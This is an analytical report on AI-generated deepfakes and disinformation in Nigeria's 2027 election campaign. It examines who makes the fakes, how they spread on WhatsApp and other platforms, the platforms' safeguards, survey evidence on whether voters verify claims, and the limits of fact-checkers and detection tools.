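Lois Ugbede, an editor at DUBAWA, told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that parties in the current campaign were already "using inflated crowds" to suggest a large following, as republished in late November in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026). She did not name a party or a picture, so readers cannot check how many people saw these images or whether party officials made them. An inflated crowd is probably harder to expose than a fake speech, because the rally did take place and only its size is false.

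The fakes with the highest reported counts do not show Nigerian politicians. They show Donald Trump.

| Date | What the fake showed | Reported reach of one post |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Tinubu promising petrol at ₦100 a litre | 91,200 views on X |
| August 2024 | Trump asking Nigerians to vote for him in return for free visas | 73,500 likes and 17,700 shares on TikTok |
| May 2025 | Trump talking about Nigeria's oil, politics and military | 421,500 views on TikTok |
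| By mid-2025 | Trump announcing changes to immigration rules for Nigerians | 871,000 views on X |
| July 2025 | Obi having tea with Abacha | 134,000 views on X |
| May 2026 | Tinubu's three voice notes | 211 likes and 25 shares on TikTok |

All of these figures come from Dubawa, and Mom (2024) also gives those for the August 2024 video. The figures leave out copies on other platforms and in private chats, so they understate the spread. But one person can account for several views, some viewers live abroad, and many people laugh at a clip without believing it. Even if each of the 871,000 views had come from a different Nigerian voter, the video would have reached less than 1% of the 2023 register. Fact-checkers tend to investigate posts that are already popular, so a typical fake probably reaches far fewer people than these did.

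### Who makes them

Some makers are entertainers whose comedy becomes misinformation when other people pass it on as real. TheCable traced a video of President Tinubu making a stern announcement about respect and order to a TikTok user with about 15,500 followers. The user's other videos showed Tinubu announcing a "heartbreak allowance" and joining the fan club of the singer Wizkid. He writes in his profile that he makes his videos with AI and does not mean to mislead anyone. But WhatsApp users had forwarded the clip many times, and people who received it there did not see his profile.

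Others make fakes for money. In February 2026 a Lagos court remanded a businessman accused of using cloned images of Obi to advertise a currency-trading scheme (Arise News, *Court Remands Lagos Businessman Over N230m Forex Scam*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he and others still at large presented Obi as someone who had benefited from the scheme. In a similar fake, Senator Saliu Mustapha appeared to endorse a Ponzi scheme under the logos of Arise TV and the BBC. These swindlers want to use a politician's fame and probably don't care about the election. If Folorunsho is right about the affiliate code, the Tinubu voice notes were also made for money, and a recording that the presidency saw as part of a coordinated campaign was meant to attract customers.

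People seem to have been using VDM's face to attract viewers for years. The 2024 video of Trump asking Nigerians for votes came from a TikTok account called verydarkblackman09. Mom described the account as linked to VDM, but Dubawa later found nothing to confirm that he ran it.

Party supporters are another large group. In 2023, fake videos showed Trump, Elon Musk and Hollywood actors endorsing Obi. Dubawa attributes them mainly to the "Obidients", Obi's enthusiastic online followers, who are not formally part of any campaign. Supporters of Atiku and Tinubu also used doctored photos and videos extensively. Candidates can benefit from such fakes without having ordered them, and an agreement between parties to avoid AI fakes would not bind many of the people who make them.

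Supporters and paid influencers are harder to tell apart. Sarki, who posted the picture of Obi with Abacha, calls himself a "Reputation builder and seller" in his profile, which sounds like an advertisement for political work. THE TROJAN BEAST's timeline is full of AI content that appears to malign Obi. This hints at paid work, but nobody has produced a contract or a record of payment for the picture, and many partisans attack the other side without being paid.

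A party with money could organise the production of fakes on a much larger scale, and it might not show up in the cases investigators have traced, because amateurs who post from their own accounts are easier to find than professionals who hide. The known makers are probably typical of the people who produce most of the fakes, but the most damaging one could come from someone quite different.

### Foreign influence, perceived and documented

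SBM also asked respondents about foreign influence, and 35.7% named the United States as the main foreign actor, 11% named China and 7.5% named the United Kingdom. Another 11.9% answered "Dollar", which SBM treats as a colloquial way of expressing the same concern about America. SBM concludes that Anglo-American influence accounts for "more than half the electorate's concerns".

That conclusion depends on the answer "Dollar". The United States and the United Kingdom together come to 55.1% with it, but only 43.2% without it. "Dollar" could just as well refer to money in politics. Nigerians often complain that politicians hand out dollars to delegates at party primaries, so someone who gives that answer may be thinking of a Nigerian buying votes with foreign cash.

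The percentages correspond to about 358 people who named one of the two countries and 99 who said "Dollar". SBM's majority requires at least 57 of those 99 to have meant American influence. Even if all of them did, the sample is too small to be confident of a majority. With the design effect implied by Yiaga Africa's poll, the margin of error on 55.1% is about 5.7 points, so the true figure could be just under half. The data support only the weaker claim that the United States is the most commonly named country.

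The question was also about influence in general, so respondents may have been thinking of diplomacy, aid or military pressure. In November 2025 Trump publicly threatened military action in Nigeria over the killing of Christians, and American forces carried out strikes in the north-west the following month. Respondents therefore had good reason to think of the United States without having seen an American deepfake. The many fake videos of Trump may have added to the impression. Dubawa presents these videos as a sign that foreign actors are trying to shape Nigerian debate, but it does not identify a foreigner behind any of them, and a Nigerian who wanted online views could have made them just as easily.

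The best-documented foreign operations differ considerably from those respondents described. Dubawa writes that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, and Team Jorge, a group of Israeli hackers for hire, were implicated in the 2015 presidential campaign, where they aimed to discredit opposition candidates and disrupt their communications. In 2019 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts run by the Israeli firm Archimedes Group, which had targeted Nigeria and several other countries. Such firms work for whoever pays, including politicians in the country concerned, so Nigerians can themselves buy "foreign influence". All of these operations took place before generative AI was widely available.

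Russia was not among the three countries respondents named most often, so its share must be below 7.5%. Dubawa nevertheless describes an active Russian "franchising strategy" in Africa, in which Russian organisers send guidelines and payments to local residents and influencers, who produce the content. The content therefore looks home-grown and is more likely to get past the platforms' moderators. In March 2020 Facebook removed a network that people in Ghana and Nigeria had been running on behalf of individuals in Russia. The network shows that Russian organisers could recruit Nigerians, but it is weak evidence of attempts to sway Nigerian voters, because its main target was the American public. Dubawa also reports that Iran has run disinformation campaigns in Nigeria through proxy accounts.

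Investigators have not publicly traced any of the AI-generated fakes described here to a foreign government. The Russian method would make such a link hard to find, because real Nigerians post the fakes from their own accounts and only the payment comes from abroad.

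## How political content spreads on WhatsApp and other platforms

In its account of how fakes reach voters, SBM reports that 52.1% of the 829 people it surveyed named social media as their main source of political news. It also reports that 95.1% of Nigerians who are online use WhatsApp, but that figure includes people who use the app only to talk to relatives or buy things.

According to TechCabal, SBM's 52.1% figure covers platforms "such as WhatsApp, Facebook, X and TikTok". SBM's summary gives no separate figure for WhatsApp, so the 52.1% is not the share of Nigerians who get their politics from WhatsApp alone. A separate figure would be useful because private chats are much harder to moderate than public feeds.

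The 52.1% who relied mainly on social media were about 432 people. Applying the design effect from Yiaga Africa's poll gives a margin of error of about 5.7 points, so the true figure could be below half. The South East also raises the total, since about 85 of the 103 respondents there relied mainly on social media, compared with about 48% of respondents in the other five zones combined.

### How many Nigerians are online

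Estimates of Nigeria's online population vary widely. Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria faces its first ‘deepfake election’, new report warns* covers a study by the communications consultancy Bloomwit Africa, which uses figures from the data publisher DataReportal. Techpoint Africa's *How AI could disrupt Nigeria’s 2027 election* reports more people with internet access but a surprisingly low number of WhatsApp users.

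| Measure | Figure | Base | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media is the main source of political news | 52.1% | SBM's respondents | TechCabal |
| Use WhatsApp | 95.1% | Internet users | TechCabal |
| Use WhatsApp | 96.5% | Internet users | Financial Nigeria |
| Internet users | 109 million | Whole country | Financial Nigeria |
| People with internet access | 142 million | Whole country | Techpoint Africa |
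| Active WhatsApp users, April 2024 | 51 million | Whole country | Techpoint Africa |

The 142 million figure may count subscriptions rather than people, which would make it too high because many Nigerians have SIM cards from more than one network. The WhatsApp figures are harder to reconcile. If 95.1% of 109 million people used the app, it would have about 104 million Nigerian users, twice the 2024 count. WhatsApp has probably grown since then, but not by that much. Percentages like these usually come from online questionnaires, and people who answer those tend to use apps more than others do.

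Many voters are not online. Mayowa Tijani, a fact-checker at TheCable, told Techpoint Africa that these voters are the bigger part of the voting population, and urged campaigns against misinformation to use radio. His estimate seems doubtful, because Nigeria has 109 million internet users and only about half of its roughly 240 million people are adults. But his advice is sensible, since Afrobarometer's surveys have repeatedly found that radio is the most widely used source of news across Africa, and nearly half of SBM's respondents named something other than social media as their main source. SBM's summary does not report how many of them chose radio or television.

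### From a public post to a private chat

The comic AI video of President Tinubu that TheCable traced to TikTok spread from a public feed into WhatsApp chats, which is probably a common route.

While a video is on TikTok, the company holds the file and knows who posted it and how many people have watched it. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and it looks for unlabelled AI material using automated detection and Content Credentials, according to Political Economist's *TikTok removes 4m videos, disrupts 86,000 LIVE sessions in Nigeria*. Content Credentials are signed records attached to files that show how the files were made. If a video generator attaches one, TikTok can label the clip even when the person posting it does not. But many free programs attach no record, and anyone can make a copy without one by filming the screen.

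TikTok can remove a video that breaks its rules. If its fact-checkers cannot verify a claim, it can put a warning banner on the video, as TikTok (2023) promised to do before Nigeria's last general election. It can also stop recommending a video, which leaves it up but reduces its audience.

TikTok took down 4,021,252 videos in Nigeria in the last quarter of 2025, 98.4% of them within 24 hours of posting, according to Brand Spur's *TikTok Continues To Strengthen Safety Measures In Nigeria* (2026). These numbers cover every kind of violation, from nudity to scams, and TikTok does not say how many of the videos were political fakes. The 98.4% also excludes any videos that TikTok missed. About 64,000 of the removed videos stayed up for more than a day. The TikTok post of the fake Tinubu voice notes was still up on 29 May, three days after the video it was copied from appeared.

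X has similar powers but relies more on its users. Volunteers write corrections through its Community Notes system, and a note appears on a post only if people who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. A note on a Hausa clip therefore needs enough raters on each side who understand Hausa. TechCabal's *Nigeria’s 2027 election may be decided by algorithms before anyone votes* reported that earlier in 2026 a deepfake of Tinubu defying a war threat from Donald Trump, followed by an AI Trump mocking him, went viral on X. Dubawa identified it as a fake partly from the unnatural body movements.

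When someone downloads the video and sends it to a WhatsApp group, the group's members don't see the creator's profile or the critical comments from the public site, and they usually don't see any warning that appeared there.

### What WhatsApp can do without reading messages

WhatsApp can't read users' encrypted messages, but it knows which accounts exist, which groups they belong to and how fast they send messages. It can use this information to ban accounts that behave like automated bulk senders. Gbenga Sesan, who founded the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, says that troll farms (organised teams running fake accounts) become active around elections. Banning accounts for suspicious behaviour could catch some of them without anyone having to judge whether their messages are true.

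WhatsApp's main defence against rumours is to slow forwarding. Under limits introduced in stages between 2018 and 2022, a user can forward a message to at most five chats at once, and only one of those can be a group if the user received the message as a forward. After a chain of five or more forwards, the app labels the message "Forwarded many times" and lets people forward it to only one chat at a time. The phone counts the forwards, so WhatsApp doesn't need to see the content.

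A group can have up to 1,024 members, so the first person to forward a video could still reach about 5,000 people in a few seconds. The limits also apply to each forward separately, so a determined user can keep forwarding the same video. Saving the video and sending it as a new file resets the count and removes the label.

WhatsApp announced in 2020 that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% after it introduced the one-chat limit. This is the company's own figure, and it would not count people who saved a file and sent it as a new message. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), an independent study of the earlier five-chat limit, used data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia to simulate messages spreading like an infection. In the simulation, the limit delayed the spread considerably but could not stop content that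 people were very keen to share. Such a delay can give fact-checkers time to respond, but it is of little help when a fake is released the night before the vote.

WhatsApp has argued that most of its service is too private for mass persuasion. Daniels, then its vice president, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that over 90% of messages in Brazil were between two people and that most groups had about six members. But political rumours could spread mainly through the small share of messages sent to large groups. The limit on group size has also risen since then, from 256 members to 1,024. Reaching a million people through full groups with no shared members would now take about 980 groups, down from about 3,900.

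Users can also let outsiders see a message. If someone reports a chat, WhatsApp receives the most recent messages from it and can act against the sender. Fact-checkers run tip lines, asking the public to forward suspicious messages to a WhatsApp number. In Nigeria's 2023 election, the Centre for Democracy and Development (CDD), a West African research group, ran a chatbot that let people report claims, according to mySociety's *Countering information disorder in Nigerian elections*.

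Comprova, a group of Brazilian newsrooms, ran a tip line that gathered more than 100,000 messages around the country's 2018 election. Burgos, in *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, describes the typical example as a real photograph of voting machines, taken out of context to allege fraud. The messages were not a representative sample of WhatsApp, because people only send in what they already find suspicious, so a convincing deepfake might never be reported.

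TechCabal's statement that AI content in private chats and groups "cannot be detected or moderated" is therefore right about automatic scanning but slightly too strong overall. It also does not apply to WhatsApp Channels, the app's public broadcast pages. These are not end-to-end encrypted, so WhatsApp can see and remove a fake that a party or an influencer posts there.

### Back into public view

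Fakes can also spread from WhatsApp to Facebook or X when someone uploads a video they received. The video arrives as a new file with no record of where it came from. The platform may recognise it by comparing it with fakes it has already removed, but cropping, compression or a new caption makes a match harder. By then the original poster may be impossible to trace, as the police may have discovered with the Tinubu voice notes.

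Bloomwit warns companies that a story has often circulated in closed channels for a day before it reaches the outlets they monitor. Its director, Oti Egwu, says that AI and encrypted networks have cut the time for responding to a falsehood from hours to minutes. The firm advises clients on this problem, and the article contains no measurements, so both claims are best read as professional opinion.

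Fake content can also spread offline. Charles Ekpo, a lecturer in peace studies at Arthur Jarvis University, told Techpoint Africa that people can print a false statement from X and hand it out. Readers of the printed copy would not see a correction posted under the original.

### What the companies have promised Nigeria

In February 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and other technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI in elections. It expired at the end of that year, so Nigeria depends on what each company chooses to do. Dave Leichtman, who runs Microsoft's election work, said at a forum in Abuja in October that his company still keeps to its commitments, according to *2027* (Taiwo-Obalonye, 2026).

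TikTok announced the most detailed plan on 16 November. It includes an in-app Election Centre developed with INEC and a Nigerian elections taskforce drawn from TikTok's cybersecurity, misinformation and integrity teams. DUBAWA is supplying videos on how to spot manipulated content, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported. TikTok also restricts political advertising and has helped train more than 300 journalists with the Nigeria Union of Journalists, according to Precious's *2027 elections* (2026). Code for Africa, a civic technology network, reviews doubtful posts for TikTok and classifies them as accurate, false or unverified, BusinessDay reported.

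The Election Centre opened two months before the presidential vote, which is early for TikTok. TikTok (2025) announced its centre for Tanzania on 22 October 2025, a week before polling day. Its centre for Nigeria's 2023 election came less than four weeks before the vote. When TechCabal tried it, three of five voter-education videos would not play inside the app, although they played on the government website that hosted them. The material was in Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin but not in Hausa, the main language of the north.

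A good information page can help voters find out where to vote, but it does not stop people from watching fake videos. TikTok's taskforce matters more for preventing that, and its work will be easier to judge if TikTok publishes how many fake Nigerian political videos it found and how quickly it acted on them.

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram as well as WhatsApp, so its decisions probably matter most. Its detection systems or human moderators can label AI material on Facebook. Since 2024 it has required political advertisers to disclose realistic images, video or audio that they have made or altered digitally. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States but keep it running in other countries for the time being. In October 2026 it joined Google and Microsoft in pledging to help INEC tackle false claims (Suleiman, 2026, *Meta, Google, Microsoft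 to support INEC in tackling false claims*).

The same three companies and INEC are backing an AI hackathon, a contest to build useful software quickly. The final is in Lagos on 16 December, and selected projects will receive technical support afterwards, according to Suleiman (2026), in *INEC, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Rise Networks launch AI hackathon*. The presidential vote is 31 days after the final. A simple tool might be ready by then, but there would be little time to get people to use it.

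Google owns YouTube, which since 2024 has required creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content. At the Abuja forum, Adewolu Adene, Google's head of public policy for West Africa, said the company was working with civic groups to help its systems better understand local languages. He said Google lacked enough training data and that it would be "deceitful" to claim it had perfected a solution. Such systems learn from examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless, and far fewer of those exist in Hausa or Igbo than in English.

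Participants at the forum pointed out other gaps. Iveli Ube, who runs a civic group, said that online abuse of women is often in languages other than English. Rosemary Joines described users who begin a live broadcast with harmless talk and later switch to misleading claims. TikTok does monitor live video, and it interrupted more than 86,000 live sessions in Nigeria in the last quarter of 2025, but the total doesn't show how many involved politics. None of the big platforms seem to have made public how many of their moderators work in Nigerian languages.

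Leichtman said Microsoft would take INEC's final list of candidates and restrict its image generator from depicting the people on it. This would prevent some fakes from being made, but only with Microsoft's own tools, and it would not address cloned voices or pictures of inflated crowds. He also offered to send someone to a Nigerian election situation room, where organisations watch for threats together, if the organisers invite the company.

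X signed the 2024 accord but seems to have made no comparable promise for this election. The gap is notable because several of the most-viewed fakes Dubawa found were on X.

### How open the path is

The summary of SBM Intelligence's July report describes AI moderation on most platforms as "absent or ineffective", and the path from AI content to a mass audience as "essentially unobstructed". But TikTok and Facebook already had rules and detection systems when the report was published, so "absent" is wrong for them. Moderation may still be ineffective, though nobody has shown this. Researchers could test it by recording how many of a few hundred known Nigerian fakes the platforms labelled or removed, and how long that took.

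Published fact-checks are not enough to judge how well platforms remove fakes. Dubawa found one fake video with 871,000 views on X, which shows that a fake can get through. But fact-checkers mostly see the fakes that stay up. A video that TikTok removes within an hour will probably never appear in a fact-check, so any list of published cases makes the platforms look worse than they are.

SBM has a stronger case on WhatsApp. Forwarding limits slow true and false messages alike, and nothing in a private chat automatically warns that a voice is synthetic. A fake that people badly want to share can spread widely before anyone outside those chats sees it. However, most posts on any platform reach few people, and a fake needs thousands of users to find it worth passing on. Fakes face light obstruction on public feeds and less on WhatsApp, but their reach on both depends largely on public interest.

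### Experiments on WhatsApp

Some of the best evidence of how much misinformation people receive through WhatsApp comes from Brazil. In the weeks before the country's 2022 presidential election, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues ran what they call a multimedia deactivation experiment, described in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*. They paid a randomly chosen group of users to stop viewing photos, videos and audio they received on the app, though these users could still read text messages. A comparison group used WhatsApp much as usual. The researchers then asked both groups about false rumours that had circulated during the campaign.

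People who cut out the media came across fewer of the false rumours. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, this is good evidence that WhatsApp media was itself a source of exposure to rumours, which supports SBM's emphasis on the app. But *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the change had limited effects on what participants believed or how polarised they were.

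The study appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, but its data predate the current video generators. It also lasted only a few weeks, and the participants' friends and families kept using WhatsApp normally, so participants could still hear rumours in conversation. Such an experiment cannot show what would happen if a whole country received fewer fakes.

Brazil's electoral court also signed agreements with WhatsApp, Twitter, the video app Kwai and other platforms before the 2022 vote. Nigeria does not seem to have a similar arrangement. WhatsApp helped the court build a chatbot that gave out election information and let voters submit questions and content to fact-checkers, according to *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024). The partnership began with the 2020 local elections, so the court had two years to improve it, whereas INEC has about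 six weeks.

In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020) tested WhatsApp as a way to spread corrections in Zimbabwe. They worked with a civic group that sent a WhatsApp newsletter to about 27,000 subscribers, and randomly varied when subscribers received messages correcting false claims about COVID-19. In a survey of 864 people, those who had received the corrections scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions about the virus, a modest but useful gain. But the subscribers had chosen to hear from a group they trusted. A correction from INEC, which many Nigerians distrust, might do less well, and it would reach few people in private groups unless a member forwarded it.

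## How voters and fact-checkers verify claims, and the South East result

A fake that gets past the platforms can still fail if the recipient checks it. TechCabal reported that 53.3% of SBM's respondents said they compare political claims with other news sources, 20.9% search online and about 12% do not verify them. If each person could give only one answer, the remaining 14% or so chose something else, such as asking a friend. SBM's summary gives no figure for these other answers.

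SBM worries about the 12%. The 74% who said they check deserve at least as much doubt.

### Why people may overstate how much they check

SBM's interviewers asked people face to face whether they check facts, and most people feel they should, so respondents had a reason to say they do. Self-reports about news are often very inaccurate. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009), Prior compared Americans' claims about watching television news with audience ratings and found that people overstated their viewing about threefold on average. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for fact-checking in Nigeria. If a third of the people who told SBM they check claims usually don't, the real non-verification rate would be about 37%.

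People also tend to check only what looks doubtful. In 2025 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked people in dozens of countries what they do with information they think might be wrong. Turning to news sources they already trust stood out among the answers, as Nielsen explains in the institute's *How people check if information is real or fake* (2025). This habit helps against clumsy fakes, but people may never suspect a good deepfake and so may not check it.

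In five experiments, Aslett and colleagues found that Americans who searched online about a false news article became more likely to believe it, partly because searches often turned up unreliable sites with similar claims (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2024). A Nigerian who searched for the Tinubu voice notes in late May could have found the president's adviser blaming the wrong man.

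Comparing a claim with the news is probably the better method, and many Nigerians trust the news. In the latest Reuters Institute survey, 68% of Nigerian respondents did, which put the country joint first among 48 markets. The respondents were English-speaking internet users aged 18 to 50, and were richer and better educated than most Nigerians. Trust in the news also makes people more likely to believe a fake that looks like a news broadcast.

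### How well people spot fakes unaided

Experiments suggest that most people who try to recognise a fake by eye or ear, without looking anything up, do only slightly better than guessing. Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. People did best with audio, at 62%, and worst with text and still images, at 52% and 53%. Many of the fakes in those papers came from older, cruder software.

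Newer studies also found that people struggle to recognise cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners pairs of recordings and asked whether the speaker was the same. When the pair was a real voice and its clone, listeners said the speaker was the same about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised a synthetic one only about 60% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real voices to be human, so they could barely tell the two apart.

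None of these researchers tested Nigerian voices. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues found little difference in how well listeners detected fakes in English and Mandarin, which suggests that this ability does not depend much on the language. But the software that makes the fakes works better in some languages than others, so wrong tones may still give away a fake in Yoruba.

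Laboratory results probably overstate how well the public can detect cloned voices. Participants know that some of the clips are fake and listen for faults, often on decent headphones. A person who receives a voice note from a cousin has no warning and may play it through a phone's loudspeaker in a noisy street. Knowing a politician's voice well should help, but cloning software is built to copy the features that make a voice familiar.

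### The South East figures

SBM's "Southeast Paradox" is based on three percentages. About 103 of the 829 respondents came from the South East, so readers can convert the percentages into numbers of respondents and work out the figures for everyone else.

| Answer | South East (103 people) | Other five zones (726 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Social media is the main source of political news | 85 (82.5%) | about 347 (48%) |
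| Do not verify political information | 44 (42.7%) | about 55 (8%) |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI-generated misinformation | 40 (38.9%) | about 511 (70%) |

Respondents from the South East made up an eighth of the sample but about 44% of those who said they do not verify claims. In the rest of the country, only about 8% said they do not verify. SBM's national figure of 12% therefore averages two very different rates and doesn't describe the South East or the rest of the country particularly well.

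With 103 people in the South East sample, the margin of error is about 9.4 points on the concern figure and 9.6 on the non-verification rate, before allowing for clustering. The true rate of concern could be from about 30% to 48%, or from 23% to 55% with the design effect from Yiaga Africa's poll. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gaps between the South East and the other zones, which are more than 30 points. The margin of error on such a gap is about 10 points, or 17 with the same design effect.

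SBM's description of the zone goes well beyond these numbers. It calls the zone a place where "almost no one cross-checks", yet only 42.7% of its respondents there said they skip verification. SBM also says that almost no one there thinks checking is necessary. It seems to infer this from the concern figure, but a person can think checking is sensible without being very worried about AI.

The figures also do not show that the people who did not verify claims were the same people who were less concerned. Of the 103 respondents, 44 did not verify and about 63 were less than very concerned, so the overlap could be anywhere from about four people to all 44. SBM has the individual answers and could quickly count the overlap.

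### Does not verifying mean sharing?

The survey does not support SBM's conclusion, quoted by TechCabal, that "more than four in ten" South East voters who see political messages on social media "will share or act on" them unchecked.

The 42.7% applies to all 103 people interviewed in the zone, including 18 whose main source was not social media. Among the 85 who relied on social media, the share of non-verifiers could be anywhere from 31% (26 people), if all 18 others were non-verifiers, to 52% (44 people), if none were. SBM's "more than four in ten" is in the middle of this range and may be right, but the published figures cannot establish it.

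The larger problem is that people who don't check information don't necessarily share it. TechCabal says these respondents do not verify information before "accepting or sharing" it, which would include someone who believes a message and never forwards anything. In the Reuters Institute survey, 63% of Nigerians said they share news through social media, messaging or email. If South East non-verifiers share news at the same rate, about 27% of the zone's respondents both skip checking and share at least some news, though nobody shares everything they receive. The real figure could be lower, since some people skip checking because politics bores them, or higher if the non-verifiers are mostly political enthusiasts.

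Checking does not reliably stop people from sharing, either. Pennycook and colleagues found in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021) that Americans were willing to share many headlines they could recognise as false when asked to judge accuracy. A partisan who knows that a clip of a rival is probably fake may share it because it is funny or damaging. The 12% could therefore be much too high or too low as an estimate of how many voters would spread a fake.

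### Other explanations for the South East result

SBM treats the result as a sign of complacency across the South East. But it seems to have interviewed people in only one place there, possibly in Anambra, one of the zone's five states, so it cannot tell whether the result reflects the whole region, one town and its markets, or the few interviewers who worked there. An interviewer who puts people at ease, or who reads out "I don't verify" as a normal answer, will hear that answer more often. If that happened in the South East, respondents there might have been more honest than the others, and the 8% elsewhere would be the less believable figure.

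The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. Someone who follows only two trusted journalists could reasonably say they do not verify what they read. SBM has not published which languages it used in its interviews. If interviewers improvised an Igbo translation of "AI-generated misinformation", it could easily have been milder or vaguer than the English.

Voters may also not check claims because they distrust the official sources they would check against. Peter Obi won the South East, his home zone, overwhelmingly in 2023, and many of his supporters believe he was cheated out of the presidency. A voter who thinks INEC invents results has little reason to consult it about a video, and may consider deepfakes a minor problem compared with a rigged count.

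Obi's dominance might lower concern because a fake is unlikely to change many votes where nearly everyone already supports the same candidate, so people may feel safe from manipulation. Fear of violence could also leave people less concerned about AI. Armed groups have enforced stay-at-home days in much of the zone since 2021, and people who live with violence may reserve the answer "extremely concerned" for that.

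The single location is the most serious of these problems because it alone could explain the whole result. Interviews in two or three more South East states, with the interviewers rotated, would show whether the pattern holds. Until then, the result justifies studying the zone more closely but is a weak basis for calling it the country's most urgent vulnerability.

### From a tip to a verdict

People who cannot settle a claim themselves can send it to a fact-checker. One fact-checking group, Dubawa, describes its steps in *Our Fact-Check Process* (2026). It monitors the media for claims and takes tips by WhatsApp, email, Facebook and X. Editors then decide whether evidence could prove or disprove a claim, whether the claim is important enough to influence public opinion, and whether checking it would look partisan. Dubawa doesn't check predictions or mere opinions.

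At Dubawa, a researcher contacts the person who made the claim and then looks for evidence, preferring named, independent and authoritative sources. Editors check the finished article, and then a copy editor reviews it. Dubawa publishes the article with a rating. The rating is usually "true", "mostly true", "misleading", "mostly false" or "false".

Finding the original footage was the most important part of the check on the Tinubu voice notes. After a WhatsApp user sent in one version of the video, Dubawa looked for the two TikTok accounts that had posted it and found that one copy was gone. It then went through 72 hours of VDM's own posts, found the original on Instagram, and traced the genuine campaign clip inside it to a TVC News broadcast. Comparing the video with this footage proved the tampering, so Dubawa didn't need an AI detector. Dubawa's article doesn't mention contacting the TikTok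 users, although its rules require that step. They may have been impossible to reach, as anonymous posters often are.

This work takes time. VDM posted his original on 26 May, and Dubawa was still recording the fake's likes and shares on 29 May. If a similar fake appeared on the Wednesday before a Saturday election, fact-checkers might not publish a verdict until polling day.

Fact-checkers can work faster when one phone call is enough to check a claim. During the governorship election in Osun State on 15 August, an X user claimed that police had released a video of 33 "imported voters" arrested at a hotel. According to Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026), the police spokesman confirmed to fact-checkers that officers had arrested 30 men and three women for being brought in to vote. The check was quick because the police were willing to talk, but it depends on their telling the truth. A leaked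 recording of a private conversation is much harder to verify, since the people in it have good reason to deny it whether or not it is real.

Dubawa's ratings are poorly suited to recordings that are probably fake, because it has no separate rating for them. It rates manipulated content as false and puts unverifiable claims under "misleading", with a note that the evidence is insufficient. Kingsley Owadara, who founded the Pan-Africa Center for AI Ethics, recommends labels that state how confident the checker is, according to TechCabal's *Road to 2027*. "Probably fake" would often be more accurate than "false", though readers might find it less satisfying.

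### What detection tools measure

Developers train a detection tool on many genuine and synthetic recordings, and it learns which patterns separate them, such as unnaturally regular pitch or missing breaths. It then scores a new recording by how closely it resembles each group. The score does not measure whether the recorded event happened. For example, someone may splice a politician's real words into a false recording in which every sound is a genuine human voice.

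Detection tools do worst on material unlike their training examples. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. The audio detectors scored 48% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators have advanced since then, so detectors that have not been updated have probably fallen further behind.

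WhatsApp compresses voice notes to save data, which removes some of the fine detail that a detector uses. Background music, a cheap microphone or recording from another phone's loudspeaker makes detection even harder.

Accents and languages are a less well-measured problem. A detector trained on few Nigerian voices may mistake an unfamiliar rhythm for synthetic speech, or miss a clone because it has too few real examples for comparison. There seems to be no published test of the main detectors on Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba or Pidgin. Dubawa's own transcription tool gives some reason for concern. It could transcribe Nigerian English and Pidgin but struggled when speakers mixed English with Hausa, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Transcribing speech is a different task from detecting a clone, but both depend on having enough examples of how people really talk.

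Some fact-checkers no longer rely on AI detectors. Sunday Awosoro told Olutaiwo, a Nigerian reporter, that his team found two cloned recordings during Ghana's last election, one of a candidate threatening war if he lost and another of someone telling people to buy votes. The team tried AI tools on them and "they all failed", so it had to use ordinary investigation instead. He added that some tools had also labelled genuine images as AI-generated.

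Even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones when most recordings are genuine. Suppose a fact-checker receives 200 suspicious recordings, of which 20 are fake, and uses a detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. The detector will flag 16 fakes and 18 genuine recordings. A fact-checker who relied on its score alone would publish that some genuine recordings were fake, which would help politicians deny things they had really said.

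Rich countries have not solved this either. On 1 December the British government rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians because it said there was no reliable way to tell what is real (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). SBM's advice that Nigerian fact-checkers should use AI detection routinely is still reasonable, provided they treat the scores as a reason to investigate further. A searchable archive of candidates' genuine speeches might help them more, since finding the original exposed the Tinubu video.

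### How many fact-checkers Nigeria has

Nigeria's main fact-checking groups work together during elections as the Nigerian Fact-Checkers' Coalition. allAfrica's *Nigeria fact-checkers' coalition sets up Situation Rooms to fight false news* reports that the coalition began in June 2022 and includes Africa Check, FactCheckHub and Dubawa, all of which have signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). Nieman Lab's *The Nigeria Fact-Checkers’ Coalition showed how collaborative journalism can work* (2023) reported that the coalition had 31 dedicated fact-checkers for the 2023 election. That was one for every three million registered voters, and one for every 5,700 polling units.

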